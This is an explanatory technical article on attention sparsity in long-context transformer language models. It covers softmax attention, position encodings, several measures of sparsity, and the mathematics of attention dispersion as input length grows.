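# Sparse attention in long-context language models: why attention concentrates on long inputs and what that does to training

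## Attention, context length and depth in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and the number of tokens in an input is its context length. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most operations in a layer work on one token at a time, but attention moves information between tokens. It adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of information from that token and the tokens before it. Attention is sparse when most of the weights in that sum are zero or close to zero.

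The attention weights for one token always add up to 1, so on a long input most earlier tokens can get only a very small weight. The tokens with large weights determine what information reaches the current token. They also affect what the model's layers learn, because the gradients used in training pass backwards through the same weights.

Language models can now accept very long inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic lists 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2 and for the cheaper Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5. A million tokens is roughly 555,000 words, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* documentation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, whose weights are free to download, accepts up to 256,000 tokens.

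### Queries, keys, values and one worked row

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, and with it the standard form of attention. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching. The value is the material that the token passes on. To find out how much token i draws on token j, the layer takes the dot product of i's query with j's key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and divides by the square root of dₖ, the number of entries in a key:

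sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

This number is the attention score, or logit. The softmax function then turns all the scores of one query into positive weights that sum to 1:

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

The output for token i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight: pᵢ₁v₁ + pᵢ₂v₂ + … + pᵢᵢvᵢ.

The sums stop at token i because of the causal mask. A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to it, so the layer sets the score of every later token to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens add nothing to the sums.

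This example uses the four tokens "The cat looked hungry" and invented vectors with four entries each. The query of "hungry" is (2, 1, 1, 0). Since dₖ is 4, the layer divides each dot product by √4 = 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| cat | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 |
| looked | (0, 1, −1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
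| hungry | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |

"Hungry" gives almost two thirds of its attention weight to "cat". Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding one point to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 2.72. Softmax never gives a permitted token a weight of exactly zero, which is why "looked" still receives 3 per cent.

Dividing by √dₖ makes the row much less sharp. Without it the scores would be 2, 6, 0 and 4, and "cat" would take 86 per cent. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products tend to grow with the number of entries in the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so for the 64-entry keys of their model a typical score would have a magnitude of around 8. They suspected that scores this large make softmax's gradients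 almost vanish, so that training stalls.

A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, and hence its own weights. The original model used token vectors of 512 entries and eight heads of 64 entries each. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Having several heads lets the layer average separately over different kinds of match, so one head can put its weight on the previous word while another puts it on the subject of the sentence.

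### What a long input costs

Token 1 needs one score, token 2 needs two, and so on, so n tokens need a total of n(n+1)/2 scores in every head of every layer. That is 10 scores for the four-token example, about half a million for a thousand tokens, and about 500 billion for a million tokens. Doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of scores.

In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues estimated that an attention layer takes on the order of n²·d operations, where n is the number of tokens and d is the size of the token vectors. A recurrent layer, the older design that processes a text one token after another, takes on the order of n·d². Attention therefore needs less computation when n is smaller than d, as it usually was for sentences in machine translation. For very long sequences, they suggested limiting each token to a neighbourhood of r others. This reduces the computation to the order of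 r·n·d, but information from a distant token then needs up to about n/r steps to arrive instead of one. This was an early proposal for explicit sparse attention, in which the model never computes most query-key pairs.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier ones. Causal masking means that these never change as the text grows, so the model can store them in a key-value cache. This avoids recomputing them, but the processor must load the whole cache for every new token. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that arithmetic limits the speed of training and of reading the prompt, while memory traffic limits the speed of generation. It cites theoretical estimates that attention takes 70 to 80 per cent of the time per generated token at a context of 64,000 tokens.

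The cache is also large. Suppose a model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and keys and values of 128 entries. It stores about 262,000 numbers per token, or half a megabyte at two bytes per number, so a million tokens take more than 500 gigabytes. Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by letting several query heads share one key head and one value head. With eight key-value head pairs per layer instead of 32, the same cache takes about 131 gigabytes.

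In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues at Google proposed grouped-query attention, in which groups of query heads share keys and values. They tested it on T5 XXL, a model for tasks such as translation and summarisation. With separate keys and values for every head, the model took 1.51 seconds per sample and averaged 47.2 points over seven datasets. Sharing one set of keys and values among all heads cut the time to 0.24 seconds and the score to 46.6. With eight sets, the model took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1, keeping nearly all the speed gain with almost no loss in score. They made the shared versions by averaging the heads of an existing model and training it further with 5 per cent of the original compute. *HydraHead* (2026) describes grouped-query attention as the predominant choice in modern language models. The method removes no query-key pairs, so each query head still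 has its own weight on every earlier token.

### How position enters the score

The score formula does not take a token's position into account. If "The" and "cat" swapped places, each would keep its weight and the output for "hungry" would be the same. Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding sines and cosines of each token's position to its vector before the first layer. Most later methods build position into the scores instead.

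The simplest is ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases), introduced by Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) in *Train Short, Test Long*. It subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to distance, m·(i − j). The slope m is fixed in advance and differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. In the worked row, a slope of 1/2 subtracts 1.5 points from "The", 1 from "cat", 0.5 from "looked" and nothing from "hungry". "Cat" and "hungry" then tie at 0.46 each. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, the same slope subtracts 500 points, which makes the weight effectively zero. A slope of 1/256 subtracts only about 4 points over that distance, which divides the weight by roughly 50. Heads with steep slopes are therefore local by construction, while those with shallow slopes can still attend to distant tokens.

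Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, is less direct. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two arrows depends on the angle between them, so the two positions enter only through their difference. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) gives the score for a query at position m and a key at position n as

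qᵀ R(n − m) k

where R is the matrix that performs the rotations. (The division by √dₖ follows as before.) The pairs turn at different speeds: pair j turns by 10000^(−2j/d) radians per token, with d the number of entries in the query. For d = 128 the fastest pair completes a circle in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000.

Whether RoPE makes attention fade with distance is less clear than accounts of it often suggest. *Beyond Sequential Distance* lists long-range decay among RoPE's properties. *Beyond Real* (2025) does too, but adds that a query and a key with similar meaning keep a large score on average at any distance. RoPE's formula allows both. Each pair of dimensions adds a wave to the score that rises and falls as the distance grows, and if a head's queries and keys have most of their magnitude in the pairs that rotate slowly, its scores will change little over thousands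 of tokens. ALiBi imposes a preference for recent tokens, whereas under RoPE a head's preference depends heavily on what it has learned.

Position encodings are another reason to distinguish the context length used in training from the one used in evaluation. Press and colleagues trained small models on 512-token stretches of Wikipedia text and tested them on longer inputs. With the original sine-and-cosine encoding, predictions improved for the first 20 extra tokens and got worse after 50. With RoPE, they improved for up to 200. A larger ALiBi model, with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 1,024-token inputs and predicted text at 2,048 tokens as well as a sine-and-cosine model trained at that length. So attention patterns measured beyond the training length may reflect the model's response to an unfamiliar length, and need not resemble those of the same architecture trained on long inputs.

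### Depth, and how corrections travel back

A layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately. Neither block replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(LN(xₗ))

Here xₗ is the token's vector before block l, and F is the block. The running sum is called the residual stream. LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. This arrangement is called Pre-LN because the normalisation comes before the block. The original transformer used Post-LN, LN(x + F(x)), which normalises the sum. Under Pre-LN, each block receives an input of standard size, but the stream is not normalised until just before the prediction, so its variance can grow from layer to layer.

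Training compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and expresses the error as one number, the loss. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and training adjusts the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. Each layer has a Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. By the chain rule, the gradient at an early layer contains the product of all the later layers' Jacobians, and this product can shrink or grow quickly as layers are added. If each of 32 layers shrank the gradient signal by a tenth, only about 3 per cent of it would remain after passing back through them all, and if each enlarged it by a tenth, it would end up about 21 times larger. How much of this signal reaches each part of the network is usually called "gradient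 flow".

The additions in the residual stream protect the gradient. In *B2T Connection*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2022) showed that under Pre-LN the Jacobian of each block is the identity matrix plus a term for the block itself. The product of these Jacobians therefore always contains an identity term, through which the gradient passes down unchanged. Post-LN multiplies the whole gradient by the derivative of each normalisation, which can shrink it every time. In their translation experiments, Post-LN models with 18 layers each in the encoder and decoder failed to train, while Pre-LN models succeeded. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, had proved that Pre-LN gradients neither explode nor vanish at the start of training, though only for a simplified model in which every attention weight is 1/n, a uniform state that real training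 moves away from.

The identity route can also make a model slightly less accurate. Takase and colleagues compared the two designs with only six layers in each half of the model, where both trained, and Post-LN scored 26.59 against 26.10 for Pre-LN on BLEU, a standard translation measure. They traced the gap to the upper layers of the Pre-LN models, which received smaller gradients and changed the representation less. A block whose own term is close to zero doesn't harm the gradient, but it adds almost nothing to the representation.

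Gradients also pass from token to token, scaled by the attention weights. The output for "hungry" contains the value of "cat" times 0.64 and the value of "looked" times 0.03, so the correction passed back to each value is multiplied by the same factor. A token with a weight near zero gets almost no correction by this route from this query in this head. It may still get some through other heads, or through intermediate tokens in other layers. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) count on the order of n to the power L such paths in a model with n tokens and L layers.

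In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) argued that longer inputs make attention sparser, that sparser attention slows the growth of the residual stream, and that deep layers then contribute more to the result. They reported this pattern as an association across their experiments. The claim that longer inputs make attention sparser needs care. They attribute the effect partly to RoPE scores decaying with distance, which a head can largely avoid, and partly to softmax becoming more peaked over longer sequences. But each additional token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, which lowers the weight of every token already there if the scores stay in the same range.

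## What it means for attention to be sparse

As an input grows, attention can become sparser by one measure and less sparse by another. Most measures describe one row, which is the set of weights a single query gives to the n tokens it can attend to. The table defines seven measures and applies each to the "hungry" row from the four-token example, whose weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

### Seven measures of one row

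| Measure | Definition | "Hungry" row |
|---|---|---|
| Share below a threshold ε | number of weights smaller than ε, divided by n | 25% for ε = 0.05 |
| Entropy, H | −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) | 0.95 nats |
| Normalised entropy | H / ln n | 0.68 |
| Top-k mass | sum of the k largest weights | 88% for k = 2 |
| Tokens for 95% of the mass | smallest k whose top-k mass reaches 95% | 3 |
| Effective number of tokens | 1 / (p₁² + … + pₙ²) | 2.1 |
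| Exact zeros | number of weights equal to 0 | 0 |

Muhtar and colleagues relied mainly on the share below a threshold ε, which they set to 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.000001. This measure is simple to compute, but the result can depend entirely on ε.

Entropy, which needs no threshold, measures how hard it is to predict a token drawn at random with probability equal to its attention weight. It is 0 when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n weights are equal. (Natural logarithms give entropy in nats.) A row that spreads its weight evenly over k tokens has an entropy of ln k, so *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) treats entropy as roughly the logarithm of the number of attended tokens. Raising e to the power of the entropy, H, converts it back to a number of tokens, about 2.6 for "hungry".

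Because the maximum entropy grows with n, some researchers divide the entropy by it. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) does this for image models, whose tokens are patches of a picture. A score of 1 then means uniform attention for any number of patches. A query that attends evenly to half of its tokens scores 0.88 if it has 256 of them and 0.92 if it has 8,192, so the score is not the share of the context that the query attends to. If a query attends evenly to the same 64 tokens, its score drops from 0.75 to 0.46 over that range, only because there are more tokens to ignore.

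Top-k mass and the number of tokens needed to reach 95 per cent of the attention weight both come from sorting the weights and adding them up from the largest. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, define K_η as the smallest k whose top-k mass is at least 1 − η, so the count for 95 per cent is K_η with η = 0.05. *Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation* (2026) uses the same count and also expresses it as a share of all tokens.

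If we draw a token twice at random, using the attention weights as probabilities, the sum of squared weights is the chance of picking the same token both times. The effective number of tokens is 1 divided by that chance. Ecologists use the same formula, the inverse Simpson index, to measure species diversity. Because the weights are squared, small ones add almost nothing to the sum, even when there are thousands of them.

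The softmax in ordinary attention gives every permitted token a weight above zero, though the computer rounds the smallest weights to zero. Some replacements for softmax, such as alpha-entmax, produce weights that are exactly zero.

### Rows on which the measures disagree

The share of attention weights below a fixed threshold can rise with input length even when attention doesn't become more concentrated. If a query spreads its attention evenly over 256 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.0039, so none falls below a threshold of 0.001. With 8,192 tokens, each gets 0.00012, so all fall below it. The share also depends on the threshold chosen. At 0.0001, it would be 0 per cent for both lengths.

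The table compares these two even rows with two more rows of 8,192 tokens. In the first, one token holds half the mass and the other 8,191 share the rest evenly. In the second, 64 tokens share the mass evenly and the rest have a weight of exactly zero.

| Measure | Even, 256 tokens | Even, 8,192 tokens | Half on one token | Even over 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share below 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 99.99% | 99.2% |
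| Entropy (nats) | 5.5 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Top-64 mass | 25% | 0.8% | 50.4% | 100% |
| Tokens for 95% of the mass | 244 | 7,783 | 7,373 | 61 |
| Effective number | 256 | 8,192 | 4 | 64 |
| Exact zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8,128 |

The even row of 8,192 tokens is the sparsest of the four by the threshold count, which is clearly wrong. The row with half its mass on one token is harder to judge. Its entropy is 5.2 nats out of a possible 9.0, which corresponds to about 181 tokens. Its effective number is only 4, because the one large weight adds 0.25 to the sum of squares and all the others together add 0.00003. The effective number would still be about 4 with a million tokens. But it takes 7,373 tokens to collect 95 per cent of the mass, nearly as many as in the even row. This row is much sparser than the 64-token row by effective number, and much less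 sparse by the number of tokens needed for 95 per cent. The two measures disagree because the row has a sharp peak and a very broad tail, and the effective number depends almost entirely on the peak.

Random scores produce a similar conflict without any special construction. Yang and Li considered scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. As n grows, the share of tokens needed for a mass of 1 − η approaches

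Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − η) − σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 1, this gives 61 per cent of the tokens for 90 per cent of the mass, and 74 per cent of the tokens for 95 per cent. But in a row of 8,192 such tokens, only about 38 weights would exceed 0.001. A picture of this row would show a few bright spots on a dark background, and most of the mass would be in the background.

One remedy is to lower the threshold as the input grows. *BLASST* (Yuan, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method that skips low-scoring parts of the attention computation. To reach 75 per cent sparsity with Llama-3.1-8B, the method needed a threshold of about 0.0001 for 8,000 tokens and 0.00001 for 64,000, so the paper sets the threshold to a constant divided by the context length. Another remedy is to compare each weight with the largest one in its row. Yang and Li also counted the weights above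 a tenth of the maximum. For the four rows in the table, this count is 256, 8,192, 1 and 64. It correctly identifies the even rows, but it leaves out half the mass of the row with one dominant token.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008), a signal-processing paper, proposes six tests for a sparsity measure that would suit any list of numbers. Four come from the economics of inequality. One test requires the measure to stay the same when every number is multiplied by a constant, and another requires it to stay the same when the list is combined with an identical copy of itself. Counting the numbers below a fixed threshold fails both. In attention, the two changes occur together, since duplicating every token in a row doubles the number of weights and halves each one.

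Of the fifteen measures they compared, only the Gini index, the usual measure of income inequality, passed all six tests. It is 0 for both even rows, 0.50 for the row with one dominant token and 0.99 for the 64-token row. But one test requires that adding zeros to the list always increase sparsity. Attention spread evenly over 64 tokens therefore has a Gini index of 0.75 in a context of 256 tokens and 0.99 in a context of 8,192. That makes sense for a measure of inequality, but it means the Gini index doesn't help us find out how many tokens a model uses.

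### Counting over a whole matrix

The weights for an input of T tokens form a square matrix with one row per query, and the causal mask sets every entry above the diagonal to zero. Muhtar and colleagues define a head's sparsity as the number of entries below ε divided by T². Taken as written, this includes the masked entries, which make up just under half of the matrix and are always below ε. With ε = 0.001, a head that attended evenly to every permitted token would score 49.8 per cent for 256 tokens and 99.3 per cent for 8,192. This makes the percentages hard to interpret, but it does not undermine the comparison between models, because Muhtar and colleagues tested all the models on inputs of the same length and also reported entropy.

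*SampleAttention* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems. It defines "sparsity degree" as the largest share of entries that can be dropped while every row keeps a set part of its mass, such as 95 per cent. The number of dropped entries is divided by T²/2, so the masked half doesn't count. Evenly spread attention then scores close to 5 per cent for any input longer than a few hundred tokens.

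Averaging entropy over heads can also mislead. If half of a model's heads each attend evenly to 2 tokens and the other half to 2,000, the average entropy corresponds to attending evenly to about 63 tokens, which no head does.

### Implicit and explicit sparsity

Implicit sparsity occurs in full attention. The model computes a score for every permitted pair of tokens, and most of the weights come out close to zero even though no constraint requires it. In explicit sparse attention, the model never computes scores for most pairs, or it gives them a weight of exactly zero. A query that can attend to only the last 64 tokens is explicitly sparse even if it weights them all equally.

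Implicit sparsity doesn't save computation by itself, because identifying the small weights requires computing the scores first. BLASST turns implicit sparsity into explicit sparsity while a model trained with full attention is running, by leaving out the parts that would have contributed very little.

Muhtar and colleagues use the terms "implicit sparsity" and "explicit sparsity" more broadly. Their implicit sparsity includes parameters close to zero, measured as the share of parameters whose absolute value is below ε. They encourage it with weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. Parameters are often called "weights" too, but they stay fixed once training ends, while the model computes new attention weights for every input. Their explicit sparsity includes grouped-query attention and mixture of experts. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small feed-forward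 networks and sends each token through only a few of them, 8 out of 64 in their larger model.

Like grouped-query attention, mixture of experts doesn't remove any query-key pairs. A mixture-of-experts model can use full attention with evenly spread attention weights, and a model with explicit sparse attention can use all of its parameters for every token. An experiment on sparse experts is therefore weak evidence about sparse attention, even if both kinds of sparsity reduce the same quantity in the residual stream.

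### Which measure suits which question

The useful measure of sparsity for saving computation is the share of work that the processor can skip. Graphics processors handle tokens in blocks, and BLASST skips a block only if its highest score is far below the highest score found so far. If each block has 64 tokens, the 64 large weights in the last column of the table could all lie in one of the 128 blocks or be scattered over 64 of them. All seven measures would be the same, but the processor would have to handle 64 times as many blocks in the second case. BLASST also still computes every score, so skipping a block saves only part of its work. At 72 per cent sparsity, Yuan, Shinn and colleagues made the attention step 1.52 times as fast when the model reads a prompt, whereas removing 72 per cent of all the work would have made it about 3.6 times as fast.

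The share of attention mass a method keeps is a better guide to its accuracy than the number of small weights. Zhu and colleagues proved that if no value vector is larger than R, dropping 5 per cent of a row's mass changes the output by at most 5 per cent of R. The actual change is often smaller, because the dropped values can cancel each other. Suppose a method keeps only the dominant token in the row where it holds half the mass. If the other 8,191 values average to zero, the output is correct. If their average equals the dominant token's value, the output is half as large as it should be, and rescaling the kept weight to 1 corrects it. The size of the value also matters, so *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) measures a token's contribution by its weight multiplied by the length of its transformed vector.

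The most direct test of sparsity is to remove tokens and see whether the model's predictions get worse. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) kept only the N largest weights for every query in every head and layer, without retraining, then found the smallest N that kept the loss within a set tolerance, such as 5 per cent. Ranking tokens by weight times the length of the value vector, instead of by weight alone, made little difference for most of the nine models. Rescaling the kept weights to sum to 1 could reduce N substantially, so N depends on how tokens are removed as well as on the model.

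Mudarisov and colleagues also extended the context from 256 to 2,048 tokens while testing predictions of the same 128 tokens. N increased but fell as a share of the context, so attention became sparser only when measured as a share. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025) reports a similar pattern. When models could use one twentieth of the context, their relative error fell from about 0.33 at 16,000 tokens to 0.20 at 64,000, but when they could use only a fixed number of tokens, error grew with the context.

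Entropy can substitute for such tests and takes less computation. *Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation* found that, in a video model, entropy predicted the share of tokens needed for a given attention mass with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97 on a logarithmic scale. *CRISP* (2026) uses entropy to choose between two ways of skipping computation for each head. Entropy is less reliable for predicting how many tokens a model needs to stay accurate. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between entropy and the share of tokens that a task needs for 95 per cent of full performance. But finding several hidden sentences in a long text needed a share 270 times larger than finding one, although the entropies were 2.33 and 1.93, equivalent to about 10 and 7 tokens.

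If g is the gradient at a head's output for one query, the value of token j receives the gradient pⱼ·g. The squared lengths of these gradients add up to exactly the squared length of g divided by the effective number. That sum is 1/8,192 of the squared length of g in the even row of 8,192 tokens, and a quarter of it in the row with one dominant token, where nearly all of the sum comes from that token. A threshold count barely distinguishes the two rows. A very small weight still passes back a small gradient, and gradients from many queries can add up, but a skipped pair has a weight of exactly zero and passes back nothing. When Yuan, Shinn and colleagues fine-tuned a model with their method switched on, the skipped blocks received no gradient.

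## Why attention spreads or concentrates as the input grows

If the scores stay within a fixed range, softmax spreads attention out as the input grows, with every attention weight shrinking like 1/n for n tokens. Attention on a long input can be concentrated only if the best scores pull further ahead of the rest as the input grows, or if most of the added tokens score very low. Muhtar and colleagues attributed the sparser attention on longer inputs partly to softmax becoming more peaked, but softmax alone has the opposite effect.

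### Bounded scores

Suppose that all n scores of a query lie between a minimum m and a maximum M. The numerator of any weight is then at most exp(M). The denominator is a sum of n terms, so it is at least n·exp(m). Swapping the two limits gives the smallest possible weight. If δ = M − m is the spread of the scores, every weight p satisfies

exp(−δ)/n ≤ p ≤ exp(δ)/n

If δ stays the same, doubling n halves both limits. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved this as a lemma in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* and called the effect dispersion.

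They also proved that the scores in a transformer stay within a fixed range. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors come from a finite set and fit inside a bounded region. Each feed-forward block is a continuous function, so it maps that region to another bounded one. Each attention block outputs a weighted average of the values, which stays inside the region that contains them. The size of these regions doesn't depend on n, so the range of the scores doesn't either. The argument covers RoPE, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length, but not ALiBi, because its penalty grows without limit as the distance increases.

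The spread determines how long an input must be before dispersion matters. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.7 across the heads of the 2B model and 5.8 across those of the 7B model, with maxima of 14.8 and 32.7. At a spread of 5.7, no token out of 4,000 can have a weight above about 0.07. At a spread of 14.8, one token could still hold half of the attention in an input of 2.6 million tokens, so the lemma barely limits the sharpest heads at the context lengths now in use.

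The same researchers trained a small network with one attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set of at most 16 items. The network was right for 98.6 per cent of sets of 16, 53.8 per cent of sets of 1,024 and 12.4 per cent of sets of 16,384. As the sets grew, its attention spread more evenly across the items. This spreading may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, because the largest items in a bigger set are also closer in value and so harder to tell apart.

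### One relevant token

Suppose one of n tokens is relevant to a query and scores 8 points higher than the others, which all have the same score. Its attention weight is exp(8) / (exp(8) + n − 1), where exp(8) is about 2,981.

| Context length | Weight of the relevant token | Effective number of tokens | Share of weights below 0.0001 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 0% | 7.7 |
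| 8,192 | 0.27 | 14 | 99.99% | 11.2 |
| 131,072 | 0.02 | 1,993 | 99.999% | 14.0 |

The relevant token receives most of the attention in the short input and very little in the long one, although its advantage over each other token is the same. At 131,072 tokens, 98 per cent of the attention goes to irrelevant tokens. A threshold count would still show an increase in sparsity.

To keep the weight at 0.9, exp(gap) has to be nine times the number of other tokens, so the gap must equal ln 9 + ln(n − 1). Each doubling of the context adds 0.69 to the required gap, which grows without limit and reaches 16 at a million tokens.

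### What works against dispersion

The highest score usually rises as the input gets longer, because more tokens have a chance to match the query. If the scores are n independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest is about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, and the full range is about 2σ√(2 ln n). Real scores have an upper limit, as the theorem requires, but the maximum and range can still grow this way over a wide range of lengths before the scores get near that limit.

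As the context grows from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens, the best score rises by 1.1 points for σ = 1 and 4.5 points for σ = 4, according to the formula. A token needs 4.9 more points to keep its weight over the same range if the other scores don't change. So the best score can almost keep pace with a growing context for a while, but only in a head whose scores vary widely.

Position encodings can leave distant tokens with almost no weight. If every token matches the query equally well and only the ALiBi penalty differs, the effective number of tokens levels off as the input grows, at about 4 with a slope of 1/2 and about 512 with a slope of 1/256. RoPE can also lower the scores of distant tokens, but it doesn't guarantee this.

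The effect of length also depends on how much of the added text is relevant. If one token in every thousand is relevant and has the same 8-point advantage, the relevant tokens together hold 75 per cent of the attention at any length, but each gets less as their number grows. If only one token is relevant however long the text is, its weight falls as in the table. Concentrated attention is useful when few tokens are relevant, but it occurs only if their scores are much higher than the rest.

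Training can enlarge the gaps between attention scores. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) identifies attention layers in language models that learn peaked distributions over the context, and suggests that they learn them slowly. While a softmax is learning a peaked distribution, it becomes a bottleneck, and the loss falls only as a power law with exponent 1/3.

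The gaps will grow only so far. Veličković and colleagues showed that the spread of the scores can't exceed twice the product of four numbers: the largest stretching factors of the query and key matrices, the length of the query token's vector, and the length of the longest other token vector. Layer normalisation fixes the vector lengths, so a wider spread requires larger matrices. The researchers suggest that trained models don't keep enlarging the matrices because noise in the training data discourages very large parameters, and because the gradient that would lower the irrelevant scores further may vanish once attention is sharp.

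The training length therefore affects how wide the gaps become. A gap of 11.2 gives the relevant token a weight of 0.9 among 8,192 tokens, so training at that length does little to widen it further. With 131,072 tokens at evaluation, the same gap gives a weight of 0.36. Training on the longer inputs would tend to widen the gap.

### Normally distributed scores

Several groups have studied dispersion by multiplying all the scores by a factor β, the inverse temperature, before softmax. Ordinary attention has β = 1. If β is too small, attention becomes nearly uniform, and if it is too large, a single token receives all of it. The critical scale is the rate at which β would have to grow with the input length n to avoid both outcomes.

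Suppose the scores in a row of n tokens are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Leaving out a slowly varying factor, about n·exp(−x²/2) tokens score x standard deviations above the mean, and each has a softmax numerator proportional to exp(σx). The product of these two quantities gives the relative attention that tokens at x receive together, and it is largest at x = σ. The highest score in the row is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. If σ is below this value, most of the attention is shared among the many tokens that score near x = σ. If σ is above it, no tokens score that high, and the few highest-scoring tokens take most of the weight.

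Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, derived this threshold from the Random Energy Model, a physics model in which every state of a material has a random energy. Their theory covers networks with random, untrained parameters, and they use it to predict which will train. The standard deviation of the scores must grow like √(log n) to stay at the threshold. Similar tokens raise the threshold because their keys get similar scores and are harder to separate.

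A head with σ = 4 reaches its threshold when √(2 ln n) = 4, which gives n = exp(8), or about 2,981 tokens. In theory, its attention is concentrated below that length, as at 1,024 tokens, and spread out above it, as at 131,072. The table gives approximate values for a typical row, calculated from where the highest of n normally distributed scores usually fall.

| Context length | √(2 ln n) | Largest weight | Effective number | Tokens for 95% of the mass |
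|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 5 | 36 (3.5%) |
| 131,072 | 4.9 | 0.16 | 27 | 1,800 (1.4%) |
| 1,048,576 | 5.3 | 0.10 | 66 | 12,000 (1.1%) |

The head's attention spreads out gradually. At 131,072 tokens, the token with the most attention still holds about a sixth of the total. Giorlandino and Goldt expected such a gradual change in finite inputs, and they estimate that the predictions for spread-out attention become accurate only once σ is below half the threshold. For σ = 4, that requires an input of about 79 trillion tokens.

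As the context grows from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens, the number of tokens needed to account for 95 per cent of the head's attention increases 50-fold, but their share of the context falls.

A small difference in σ between heads makes a large difference in the threshold length, exp(σ²/2), which is 90 tokens for σ = 3, about 268,000 for σ = 5 and 66 million for σ = 6. The same input can therefore be longer than one head's threshold and shorter than that of another head in the same layer.

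### Tokens at equal angles

In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a model without random scores and arrived at a different scale, log n. They set the query, key and value matrices to the identity, so each token's score for another is β times the cosine of the angle between their vectors. In their simplest case, every pair of different tokens has the same cosine ρ, so a token's score is β for itself and βρ for every other token.

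They set β = γ ln n, with γ a constant. The token's own term in the softmax denominator is then n^γ, and the other terms add up to about n^(1 + γρ). Which is larger depends on whether γ is above or below 1/(1 − ρ), and this gives three regimes for long inputs:

- Below 1/(1 − ρ), the other tokens dominate and every weight tends to 1/n. Without a residual connection, all tokens become identical after one layer, which is rank collapse.
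- At exactly 1/(1 − ρ), the token keeps half of its attention for itself and spreads the other half over the rest. The cosine between tokens rises from ρ to 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ), for example from 0.5 to 0.8.
- Above 1/(1 − ρ), each token attends only to itself. The layer returns its input unchanged, and the cosine stays at ρ.

A residual connection makes the collapse less severe but doesn't change the threshold. The threshold follows the same condition as in the example of one relevant token, where the gap between the best score and the others was 8 and the best token had half of the weight when ln n was about 8. Here the gap is β(1 − ρ), and the transition comes when this gap equals ln n.

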